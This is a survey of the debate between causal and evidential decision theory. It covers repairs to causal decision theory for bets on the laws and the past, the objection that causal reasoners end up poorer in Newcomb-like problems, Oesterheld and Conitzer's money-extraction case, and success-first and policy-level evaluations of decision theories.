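The theory also needs to say how sure you must be before you cross anything out. Suppose you are only 99% sure that P determines that you keep your arm down, and 99% sure that its negation determines that you raise it. If crossing out requires certainty, you cross out nothing. With a credence of 0.9 in P, this 1% doubt raises the score for raising your arm from −1 to 8.9 and lowers the score for keeping it down from 1 to −0.1. If 99% is enough, one can ask why 98.99% isn't. Sandgren and Williamson leave the question open and say that they have no firm intuitions about the case.

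In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon accepts that the theory avoids Ahmed's counterexamples but doubts that it recommends two boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem. One version that should cause trouble is where the predictor works from the exact state of the world and the laws. An agent who is certain of this knows that if the million is there, the laws determine that she takes one box. She therefore has to rule out two-boxing with the million and one-boxing without it, so she takes one box.

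Kment has a counterexample in which the winning and losing outcomes are all possible. Someone tossed a biased coin yesterday, with a 60% chance of tails. If you raise your arm, you win $1 if either P is true or the coin landed heads. If you keep it down, you win $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. You are certain of determinism, so you know you can't raise your arm with P true. You can therefore win only with heads if you raise it and only with tails if you keep it down, so you should keep it down. But either act could lawfully win or lose, so on Kment's reading the selective theory excludes nothing. If your credence in P is 0.5, raising your arm scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 and keeping it down scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the theory favors raising it.

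### Assuming that the act is possible

Kment's own theory gives the right answer about the coin, 0.4 for raising your arm and 0.6 for keeping it down. A fact is unaffected if your decision doesn't causally influence it. The laws and the past are unaffected facts, at least when no effect precedes its cause. Kment's rule is to score an act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the unaffected facts taken together.

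The argument for the rule starts from an adviser who shares your aims and knows every unaffected fact. It makes sense to defer to such an adviser, as the two-boxer does to the friend who has seen inside the box. But if the facts rule an act out, the adviser cannot assign it a value. You can only estimate what the adviser would say on the assumption that the facts allow the act.

When you are certain that the unaffected facts settle what you do, an act is compatible with them only if you do it. Assuming that it is compatible is then the same as assuming that you do it, and the rule gives the same scores as EDT. When you are certain that they leave every act open, the assumption tells you nothing new and the rule gives the same scores as CDT. Otherwise the score is a weighted average:

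U(A) = w × (A's EDT score if the facts settle your choice) + (1 − w) × (A's CDT score if they don't)

Here w is your credence that the facts settle your choice, given that A is compatible with them.

Take the undecided agent in Newcomb's problem, with an oracle that is right 99% of the time, and suppose that she also has credence 0.5 that the unaffected facts settle her choice. One-boxing is compatible with them if they leave her choice open, which has probability 0.5, or if they settle it in favour of one box, which has probability 0.25. So w is 0.25 / 0.75, or one third, and by symmetry it is the same for two-boxing. The scores are

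- one-boxing: 1/3 × 990,000 + 2/3 × 500,000 ≈ 663,000
- two-boxing: 1/3 × 11,000 + 2/3 × 501,000 ≈ 338,000

She should take one box, even if she has very little belief in determinism. With the other figures unchanged, one-boxing scores higher once her credence that the facts settle her choice is above about 0.2%. Kment presents the theory as respecting what is right about two-boxing, but an agent who gives determinism any serious credence should rarely take both boxes under it.

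The theory also sharply distinguishes facts that determine an act from facts that nearly do. If the agent is certain that the facts give one of her acts a chance of 0.9999 without determining it, one-boxing scores 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000. If she becomes certain that the facts determine her act, the scores jump to 990,000 and 11,000. Kment replies that the jump is unsurprising because the underlying credences jump too. Her credence in the million, given that one-boxing is possible, goes from 0.5 to 0.99. This explains where the jump comes from, but it will satisfy only someone who already accepts that she should assume the act is possible.

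In the bet on the past, you are certain of determinism, so the scores are the same as EDT's and you keep your arm down. In the bet on the laws, your credences are, as before, 0.6 that D is true and you will affirm it, 0.3 that D is true and you will deny it, and 0.1 that D is false. We assume that both acts are open to you if D is false. Affirming D is possible in the first and third cases, so it scores 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. Denying D is possible in the second and third, so it scores 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25, and you should therefore affirm D.

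But the answer depends on what you expect to do. In one of Kment's examples, you have credence 0.6 that D is true and determines that you deny it, 0.1 that it is true and determines that you affirm it, and 0.3 that it is false and you could do either. Affirming D scores 0.1 / 0.4, or 1/4, and denying it scores 0.3 / 0.9, or 1/3. You should therefore deny D, a theory you think is 70% likely to be true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection.

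It is harder to accept when your credence in D is 0.9 and, having worked out that you should affirm D, you become 99% sure that you will, whether or not D is true. Denying D is now possible in hardly any case where D is true, so it scores 0.1 / 0.109, or about 0.92, while affirming D scores 0.891 / 0.991, or about 0.90. Under the rule, then, you should affirm D until you are almost certain that you will, at which point you should deny it.

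### Refusing to give a verdict

Some causal decision theorists deny that these bets are decisions. In a 2016 review of Ahmed's book on EDT, James Joyce argued that if the laws and the past determine what an agent does, she could not have done otherwise and so could not have done better. When each state she considers allows only one act, she is finding out what she will do rather than deciding it. Joyce holds that she should compare her options only in states where both are open. His argument doesn't rule out decisions in a deterministic world, because someone wondering whether to take an umbrella can divide the possibilities into rain and no rain, and neither settles what she will do.

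On Joyce's approach, if you give some credence to the laws leaving your choice open, you should raise your arm in the bet on the past, because raising it is better by $9 in every state you still consider. Schwarz reports that Joyce defends the denial of D in the bet on the laws, which follows if you ignore the states where D is true.

Kment's reply shows how badly a decision can go when it ignores states. In the reply's example, you must bet on either determinism or indeterminism, and you are almost certain that determinism is true.

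| | Determinism | Indeterminism |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Bet on indeterminism | −$1,000,000 | $1 |

If you consider only the state in which you have a real choice, you should bet on indeterminism to gain a dollar, even though you would then be almost certain that you were about to lose a million.

Sandgren and Williamson add cases in which the states only partly determine the choice. In one, there are three acts and three states, and each state rules out a different act. The first act would pay 100 in the state that rules it out, and pays nothing in the other two. The second and third acts would each pay nothing in the state that rules that act out, and pay 10 in the other two. Two acts are open in every state, so the agent has a decision to make even by Joyce's standard. She should avoid the first act, because it can never pay her anything. But if she counts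 the payoffs for impossible combinations of act and state, and thinks the state that rules out the first act is likely enough, CDT recommends that act. A theorist who can only accept or reject a problem as a whole can't give her useful advice here.

Schwarz's refusal is more modest. To evaluate an act under CDT, you need to know how likely different outcomes would be if you did it, and Schwarz suspects that for propositions like P and D this supposition is undefined. There would then be no fact about what you should do in either bet. CDT could still recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where the supposition is well defined. But Schwarz also shares the intuition that you should affirm D, and this view only stops CDT from giving the wrong answer. Schwarz is only "tempted" by it.

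### Letting credences move before judging the bets

Fusco keeps both bets but questions how Elga's proof applies to them, because it uses a single credence function for both. The two bets offer different prizes, and an agent who learns what they are may change her mind about what she will do. If she does, her credence in H also changes, since her act is evidence about the past. By the time she acts, she is therefore judging the two bets with different credences.

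For example, suppose you live in Hoboken and can either stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. You are 75% sure that you will stay. A very accurate predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that you would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that you would go. Staying has an expected payoff of 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 and going has one of 0.25 × $15 = $3.75, so you stay, and the advantage of staying grows as you become surer that you will. In a separate problem, a predictor has put $20 in your bank account if she predicted that you would stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever she predicted. Going is better by $5 at any credence, so you go. You start both problems with the same credences but act differently, and in each case you end up thinking that you chose well.

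Skyrms's procedure would keep the agent in Hoboken in the first problem. Fusco prefers a looser rule, under which the agent may choose any act that still scores at least as well as the alternatives once she is nearly certain of doing it. She may therefore go to Secaucus for the $15, even though she started out expecting to stay.

If she faces Elga's two problems at once, she has a third problem in which the prizes add up. In Fusco's version, she gets $1,000 for keeping her hand down and a further sum for giving a true answer about D. If that sum is $2,000, she may raise her hand to affirm D. If it is $100, she should keep her hand down. Fusco argues that both answers are consistent with two-boxing, because neither act dominates the other when the sum is above $1,000.

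This reply finds a gap between the proof and the charge against CDT, but shifting credences alone aren't enough to rescue CDT. If the agent holds the past fixed, denying D scores 0.1 higher than affirming it in the earlier example, whatever she expects to do, so affirming it fails even Fusco's looser test. If she holds the laws fixed, the problem arises in Elga's bet on the past instead. Suppose her credence in D is 0.9, and she gets a million if H is true and a thousand for keeping her hand down. Then raising it scores at least 900,000 and keeping it down scores at most 101,000, whatever she expects to do. Under each of these rules, one of the two desired answers fails in every state of mind she could reach by deliberating. So Fusco needs some other rule for supposing acts, and deliberately says very little about it.

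### Holding different things fixed in different decisions

The table compares the repairs on the three problems. The bet on the past is the one about raising your arm, and Newcomb's problem is in its usual version.

| Repair | Bet on the past | Bet on the laws | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Lewis's counterfactuals) | Raise your arm | Deny D | Both boxes |
| Dorr: let the past vary | Keep it down | Affirm D | Both boxes |
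| Impossible worlds, or a bet on the actual laws | Raise your arm | Affirm D | Both boxes |
| Selective theory alone | Keep it down | Deny D | Both boxes |
| Selective theory with robust laws | Keep it down | Affirm D | Both boxes |
| Kment | Keep it down | Usually affirm D | One box, unless determinism is very unlikely |
| Joyce | Raise your arm, if determinism is in doubt | Deny D | Both boxes |
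| Schwarz | No verdict | No verdict | Both boxes |
| Fusco | Raise your arm | Affirm D, given a suitable way to suppose acts | Both boxes |

Dorr's view and the combined selective theory both give the three answers that defenders of CDT and critics such as Ahmed could accept. Dorr's view is much simpler because it changes one thing and keeps the formula for scoring acts. Its weak point is a case in which someone bets on an exact state of the early universe, though nobody will ever be in a position to make that bet. The selective theory needs two separate repairs and still has trouble with Kment's coin.

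In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga mentions that the agent could suppose acts differently in different decisions, holding the laws fixed when she bets on the laws and the past fixed when she bets on the past. People do seem to shift in this way when they talk. McNamara (2024) traces the trouble to the classic formulation of CDT, which relies on counterfactuals. But varying the supposition would require a rule for which supposition goes with which decision, and some decisions combine the two bets.

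Suppose the agent affirms D by raising her hand and denies D by keeping it down. She gets $1,000 for keeping it down, $2,000 for a true answer, and $1,000,000 if H is true. With the credences used earlier, if she holds the past fixed, raising her hand scores 651,200 and keeping it down scores 652,400. If she holds the laws fixed, the scores are 951,800 and 51,200. She has to make a single choice, and she can't tell from the nature of the bet which pair of scores to use.

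## The objection that causal reasoners end up poorer

Critics of CDT also have a simpler objection, which concerns Newcomb's problem itself and doesn't rely on far-fetched bets about the laws of nature. One-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" because an agent who sets aside the link between her act and the prediction can expect to leave with less money than one who doesn't.

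### The argument from average winnings

Suppose the oracle is right 90% of the time about each act, and many people play. One-boxers find the million nine times in ten and win $900,000 on average, while two-boxers find it once in ten and win $101,000 on average. Everyone can work this out before playing. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes a version of the argument by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, who conclude that CDT recommends the foreseeably worse option. A two-boxer can't blame bad luck, because the more often she plays, the closer her average is likely to come to $101,000.

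As it stands, the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that an act's average return, calculated this way, is the same as its score under EDT, so claiming that a rational agent maximises it amounts to claiming that EDT is correct. Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer, and the best explanation is supposed to be that they get better advice.

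### Who had the chance of a million

Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million dollars. The opaque box was already empty when most of them chose, so they could get no more than $1,000, and they got it. Most one-boxers already had a million dollars in front of them and left $1,000 behind.

Wells supports this reply with a game about eye colour. An observer looks at each player and puts the million in the opaque box if he judges that the player has blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed players tend to take one box and green-eyed players tend to take both. The blue-eyed players get much richer, but nobody would attribute this to their choice, since they would have been richer still if they had taken both boxes. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar if the predictor scans each player's brain for a property that one-boxers tend to have. A two-boxer may wish she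 had a one-boxer's brain without wishing she had taken only one box.

The example shows that the richer group hasn't always chosen better. It doesn't show that two-boxing is right, because a player who knows her own eye colour learns nothing about the box from her choice, so EDT also recommends taking both. A one-boxer can reply that Newcomb's problem is different because the player's choice there does give her evidence about what is in the box.

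Lewis accepted that one-boxers could consistently reject his reply. If a predictor announced that he would leave a million for anyone he predicted would make the choice that EDT counts as irrational, the announcement would make that choice excellent news, and therefore rational under EDT, so such a game is impossible. Two-boxers always expect the money to go to people who choose irrationally by two-boxers' standards, but one-boxers can be in the equivalent position only by surprise, so they don't need this kind of excuse. Lewis regretfully called the argument a standoff.

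Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, questions whether two-boxers lack the opportunity to get the million. In his example, Jones can press button M, which normally does nothing, or button O, which pays $1,000. A chip in Jones's brain detects a pattern that has to occur shortly before he chooses M. If the chip detects it, a man called Black rigs the machine so that either button also pays $1,000,000. Many philosophers, following examples by Harry Frankfurt, hold that someone who controls a situation like this takes an opportunity away. If so, Jones has no opportunity to press M without getting the million. Since nobody is stopping him from pressing M, he does have an opportunity to get the million, even if he actually presses O and gets only $1,000.

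Ahmed claims only that anyone who accepts this view of Frankfurt's examples must give up Lewis's reply here. A two-boxer can also object that if the pattern was absent, Jones couldn't have chosen M in those few seconds and so had no chance of the million.

Causal decision theorists can still accept some connection between wealth and rationality. In a dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, the two-boxer decides that the sign of a rational choice is how much money it adds, not the total the chooser ends up with. If the predictor is 90% accurate, two-boxers have an average of $101,000 in the boxes and take it all, while one-boxers have an average of $901,000 and leave $1,000 behind.

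This measure sometimes favours the option with the lower average return. Suppose envelope Y contains $20, and envelope X contains $100 if a 90% accurate predictor predicted that you would take Y, and nothing otherwise. People who take X get $10 on average, $10 less than Y would have given them. People who take Y get $20, but X would have given them $90 on average, $70 more. The two-boxer in the dialogue therefore recommends X, and her opponent asks again why she isn't rich.

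### A game that evidential reasoners lose

Wells also tries to turn the taunt around with a game in which everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You can take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has foreseen which you will do and set a light:

- if the box contains the cheque and you were going to take it for free, the light is on
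- if the box contains the bill and you were going to pay, the light is off
- in the other two cases, the predictor tossed a coin to set the light

You can look at the light before you choose, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. If the predictor is perfect, the scores under EDT after looking are

| Light | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| On | 3,000 | about 2,667 |
| Off | about −3,667 | −4,000 |

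If the light is on and you pay, for example, the box must contain the cheque, because the light would be off if the box held the bill and you had been predicted to pay. An evidential reasoner who looks will therefore pay for the box whatever she sees. Before looking, she can work out that people who pay lose $2,000 on average and people who take the box for free gain $1,000 on average. So she spends $2,000 to avoid looking, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A causal reasoner looks, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and gains $1,000 on average.

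The evidential reasoner would do equally well if she could bind herself in advance to take the box for free. Wells replies that the causal reasoner can't bind herself either and doesn't need to.

Ahmed's *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* denies that Wells has described a single decision problem in which evidential reasoners do worse. On Weatherson's account of the argument, the two players are in different situations at the first stage because each knows which theory she will follow at the second. Weatherson replies that the players in Newcomb's problem differ in the same way, since a one-boxer expects a full box and a two-boxer expects an empty one. If such differences make a comparison unfair, then the original objection that causal reasoners end up poorer is unfair too.

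Weatherson has another game in which this difference doesn't arise. A coin lands, and only the player sees it. She says "up" or "down", and a demon who has accurately predicted her plan then tries to guess how the coin landed. After heads, every theory recommends "up", which pays 40 if the demon guesses correctly and 400 if he doesn't. After tails, her average payoffs are

| | Demon predicted "up" after tails | Demon predicted "down" after tails |
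|---|---|---|
| "Up" | 34 | 40 |
| "Down" | 22 | 44 |

When the demon's prediction is right, "up" pays 34 and "down" pays 44, so EDT recommends "down". The demon can then infer from her answer how the coin landed, and she averages 42 over many games. Gallow's version of CDT instead compares how much each act would gain over the other if the demon had predicted it. That gain is 12 for "up" and only 4 for "down", so the theory recommends "up". The demon then can't infer anything from her answer and has to guess, so she sometimes wins the 400 and averages 127.

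Weatherson doesn't conclude that EDT is wrong. If the 400 were only 50, the average under Gallow's theory would fall to 39.5 and EDT would be ahead. But that prize is available only after heads, when both theories give the same advice, so its size has no bearing on what to say after tails, the only case where they disagree. The averages show which theory would have been better to adopt before the game. Someone who judges acts by their outcomes, as both theories require, can't use the averages to choose between "up" and "down" once the coin has landed tails.

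### A bet that the agent could decline

A two-boxer who expects an empty box still leaves with $1,000. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer on which a causal reasoner expects to lose money, although she could decline it and lose nothing.

A seller has two boxes, each priced at $1. The buyer may buy one or neither, and she can't decide by tossing a coin. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't buy. Both of them think that the prediction is 75% likely to be right. After the price of the box, the payoffs are

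| | Predicted first box | Predicted second box | Predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the first box | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy the second box | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Whichever box she buys has only a 25% chance of containing the $3, so buying loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average. Under EDT, she should refuse to buy.

Under CDT she uses her present credences about the prediction. Call them p₁ for the first box, p₂ for the second and p₀ for neither. The first box contains money unless the seller predicted that she would buy it, so the scores are

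- first box: 3 × (p₀ + p₂) − 1
- second box: 3 × (p₀ + p₁) − 1

The two probabilities in brackets add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is one half or more. Buying that box scores at least $3 × 0.5 − $1 = $0.50, which is better than refusing. Once she has paid, she agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

The seller doesn't need to be very accurate. If she is right 60% of the time, she can put in $2.20 instead of $3. CDT then values buying one of the boxes at $0.10 or more, but the buyer loses $1 − 0.4 × $2.20 = $0.12 on average.

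Lewis's reply doesn't help here. At least one box is always full, so every buyer has the chance to win $2. Someone who predictably refuses to buy will often face two full boxes, but she opens neither, so the extra money isn't why she does better.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier decision to make the loss certain. The seller will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, after the prediction, the buyer can pay $0.20 to cancel that offer. A causal reasoner treats her future choice as something to predict. She expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so she pays the $0.20. She could have kept all her money by refusing both offers.

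One reply is that a rational agent would make herself unpredictable. If she chose a box by tossing a coin whose outcome the seller couldn't predict, she would win $0.50 on average. But the seller could watch for a coin toss and empty both boxes on seeing one, and then tossing the coin would cause the agent to lose money. Oesterheld and Conitzer also imagine that the buyer is a deterministic computer program whose code the seller has read. It would be strange to say that such a program can't follow CDT.

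A better reply concerns which credences CDT should use. Oesterheld and Conitzer use those the buyer has before she deliberates. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, prefers a version of CDT that requires an act to still have the best score when she chooses it. Buying either box fails this test, because once she is set on it, the other looks better. Refusing fails too, because if she is sure she will refuse, each box probably contains $3. Schwarz says she should stay undecided, as in Death in Damascus. If the seller can't foresee how her indecision will end, the buyer profits on average and has no reason to pay on Monday.

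If the seller can foresee it, no choice and no state of indecision is stable. Schwarz suggests that refusing is intuitively still better than buying, but also understands the view that rationality gives no advice. In that case, paying $0.20 on Monday might be sensible if you know you are inclined to do something stupid on Tuesday.

A causal reasoner could instead admit that she has no precise credences about the boxes. She might consider several probability distributions and judge each act by the distribution that makes it look worst. Each box is likely to be empty on at least one distribution, so she refuses the offer. She still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is better by $1,000 on every distribution.

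She could also follow the plan she would have committed to on Monday, which would save the $0.20. Following that plan doesn't help if the seller makes only the Tuesday offer, and it could change her choice in Newcomb's problem if she had made some trivial decision, such as whether to eat a peppermint, before the predictor examined her.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the offer a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT. It is harder to answer than the taunt about riches, because the buyer loses money she could have kept. But it counts against choosing by whatever credences you happen to start with, and causal decision theorists can reject that practice and still two-box.

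### Imposing a theory on everyone

Sjölander scores each decision theory by the average payoff that would result if a policy-maker taught it to a whole population. This addresses what would happen if people changed how they decide, which a comparison of rich one-boxers with poor two-boxers does not.

In this model of Newcomb's problem, the theory a person follows can influence the prediction as well as her act, but her act has no influence on the prediction. With the usual prizes, a theory's score is

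1,000 × (share who take both boxes) + 1,000,000 × (1 − share predicted to take both)

If everyone learns CDT, they all take both boxes. If everyone learns EDT, they all take one, provided the predictor was accurate enough for one-boxing to be better news. Let Δ be the amount by which teaching CDT instead of EDT raises the share of people predicted to take both boxes. Compared with EDT, CDT gains $1,000 per person from the transparent box and loses $1,000,000 × Δ per person, on average, from the opaque one. So CDT does better when Δ is below 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one.

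In a population of 1,000, for example, taking the transparent box brings in $1,000,000 altogether. That is exactly what the population loses if one more person gets an empty box. Here is one case on each side of the threshold:

| What the predictor relies on | Predicted to take both, under EDT | Predicted to take both, under CDT | Δ | EDT's score | CDT's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost entirely age, sex and education | 50% | 50.05% | 0.0005 | 500,000 | 500,500 |
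| Eye movements and brain activity that the teaching changes | 10% | 90% | 0.8 | 900,000 | 101,000 |

The second row gives the same averages as the original argument. In the first row, the predictor may have been very accurate before the policy, because age and education correlated with how people chose. After everyone learns EDT and takes one box, the predictor is right only half the time. So the policy-maker needs to know whether the predictions would change with the teaching, and she can't learn that from the accuracy that one-boxers appeal to.

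The comparison assumes that people know the figures their theory uses, that they act independently of each other, and that any two theories that recommend the same act to everyone have the same effect on the prediction. The score is an average over the population. Sjölander notes that a theory telling people to randomise might beat both CDT and EDT.

Apart from cases like this, Sjölander proves that CDT does at least as well as any theory that makes everyone choose the same act. The proof assumes that people's beliefs are correct and that the theory affects their payoffs only through their acts. Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption when the predictor responds to the theory itself. If Δ is large in that case, the model supports teaching EDT, although every one-boxer still leaves $1,000 behind.

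### Experiments on decision-makers

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that the right question about rationality is a policy-maker's. On this approach, a theorist should test ways of deciding as a pharmacist tests drugs, by changing one thing and observing the results. These tests are thought experiments, because the description of the problem already determines what would happen.

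In an experiment on Newcomb's problem, who ends up richer depends on what the experimenter varies. If she assigns people to acts and holds the predictions fixed, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more. If she assigns them to decision theories before the predictor examines them, those whose theory recommends one box usually get the million. Greene thinks one-boxers and two-boxers are often thinking of different experiments.

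A success-first theory recommends whatever act the most successful decision theory would recommend. It recommends taking one box even if the boxes are transparent, although EDT and CDT both recommend taking two in that case. In the smoking lesion problem, it permits smoking, because neither the agent's act nor her theory affects whether she has the lesion.

To keep the comparison fair, Greene assumes that the people in the experiment have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think. Greene also excludes games that reward or punish people for the theory they follow, such as a game where a demon kills everyone who follows CDT. Newcomb's problem is allowed because the predictor pays anyone it predicts will one-box, whatever their reasoning. For the same reason, Greene rejects the claim that the predictor rewards irrationality.

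The experiment has to start at a time when the agent could adopt a theory. If the predictor made the prediction before she was born, her theory can't have influenced it, and the experiment gives her no reason to take one box. Existing theories also have trouble with timing. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" keeps to plans she has already made, so she gains nothing if she first hears of the predictor when standing in front of the boxes. On Christopher Meacham's theory, she should follow the strategy she would have chosen before she had any evidence. But whether that strategy is to take one box depends on how likely she would have thought, at that point, that the prediction was still to come. Greene suggests that functional decision theory might avoid this problem.

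Greene's main argument is that if two people have the same aims, abilities and luck, it is odd for the more rational one to do worse. A two-boxer can agree that a different theory would have made her richer and treat that as a reason to adopt it before the prediction, as she could with a good disposition. Greene still has to show why she should follow that theory's advice after the prediction. The experiment on theories doesn't show this, because it never compares one-boxing with two-boxing after the same prediction.

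### Becoming someone who would act that way

*Newcomb University* (Elga 2019), a short play, makes both sides look foolish. Professor Causey works in a building with electrical outlets that scan people's brains as they approach. If an outlet predicts that someone will touch it, it shocks them either way, but the shock is slightly worse if they don't touch it. If it predicts that they won't, it never shocks them, and it would play a pleasant tune if they touched it. Causey touches every outlet to reduce the shock, and gets shocked every time. Children and new students walk past unharmed.

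Causal decision theorists can agree that Causey would benefit from becoming someone who leaves outlets alone, and that he might be irrational not to try, or not to find another job. But once an outlet has predicted that he will touch it, not touching it would only get him the worse shock.

In the next scene, Professor Evidentia is about to give a visitor an electric shock out of kindness. A device scanned them both last week. If it predicted that Evidentia would shock the visitor today, it did nothing. If it predicted that she wouldn't, it had the visitor shocked twenty times last week. Evidentia doesn't know which happened, and she refuses to let the visitor tell her. Under EDT she should give the shock, because the visitor's expected total is then about one shock instead of about twenty.

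Elga points out that the two situations have the same structure, so neither theory supports the view that both professors are irrational. Elga suspects that the details of at least one situation mislead us, for example because the outlets look like ordinary ones. Each side therefore has to explain why the other's example is so persuasive.

Evidentia's case also separates the disposition to shock from the act of shocking. Before last week's scan, it would have been kind of her to become someone who shocks her visitors, because that would have spared this one twenty shocks. Today the visitor has either had the twenty shocks or not, and she remembers which, so if Evidentia fires, the visitor just gets one more.
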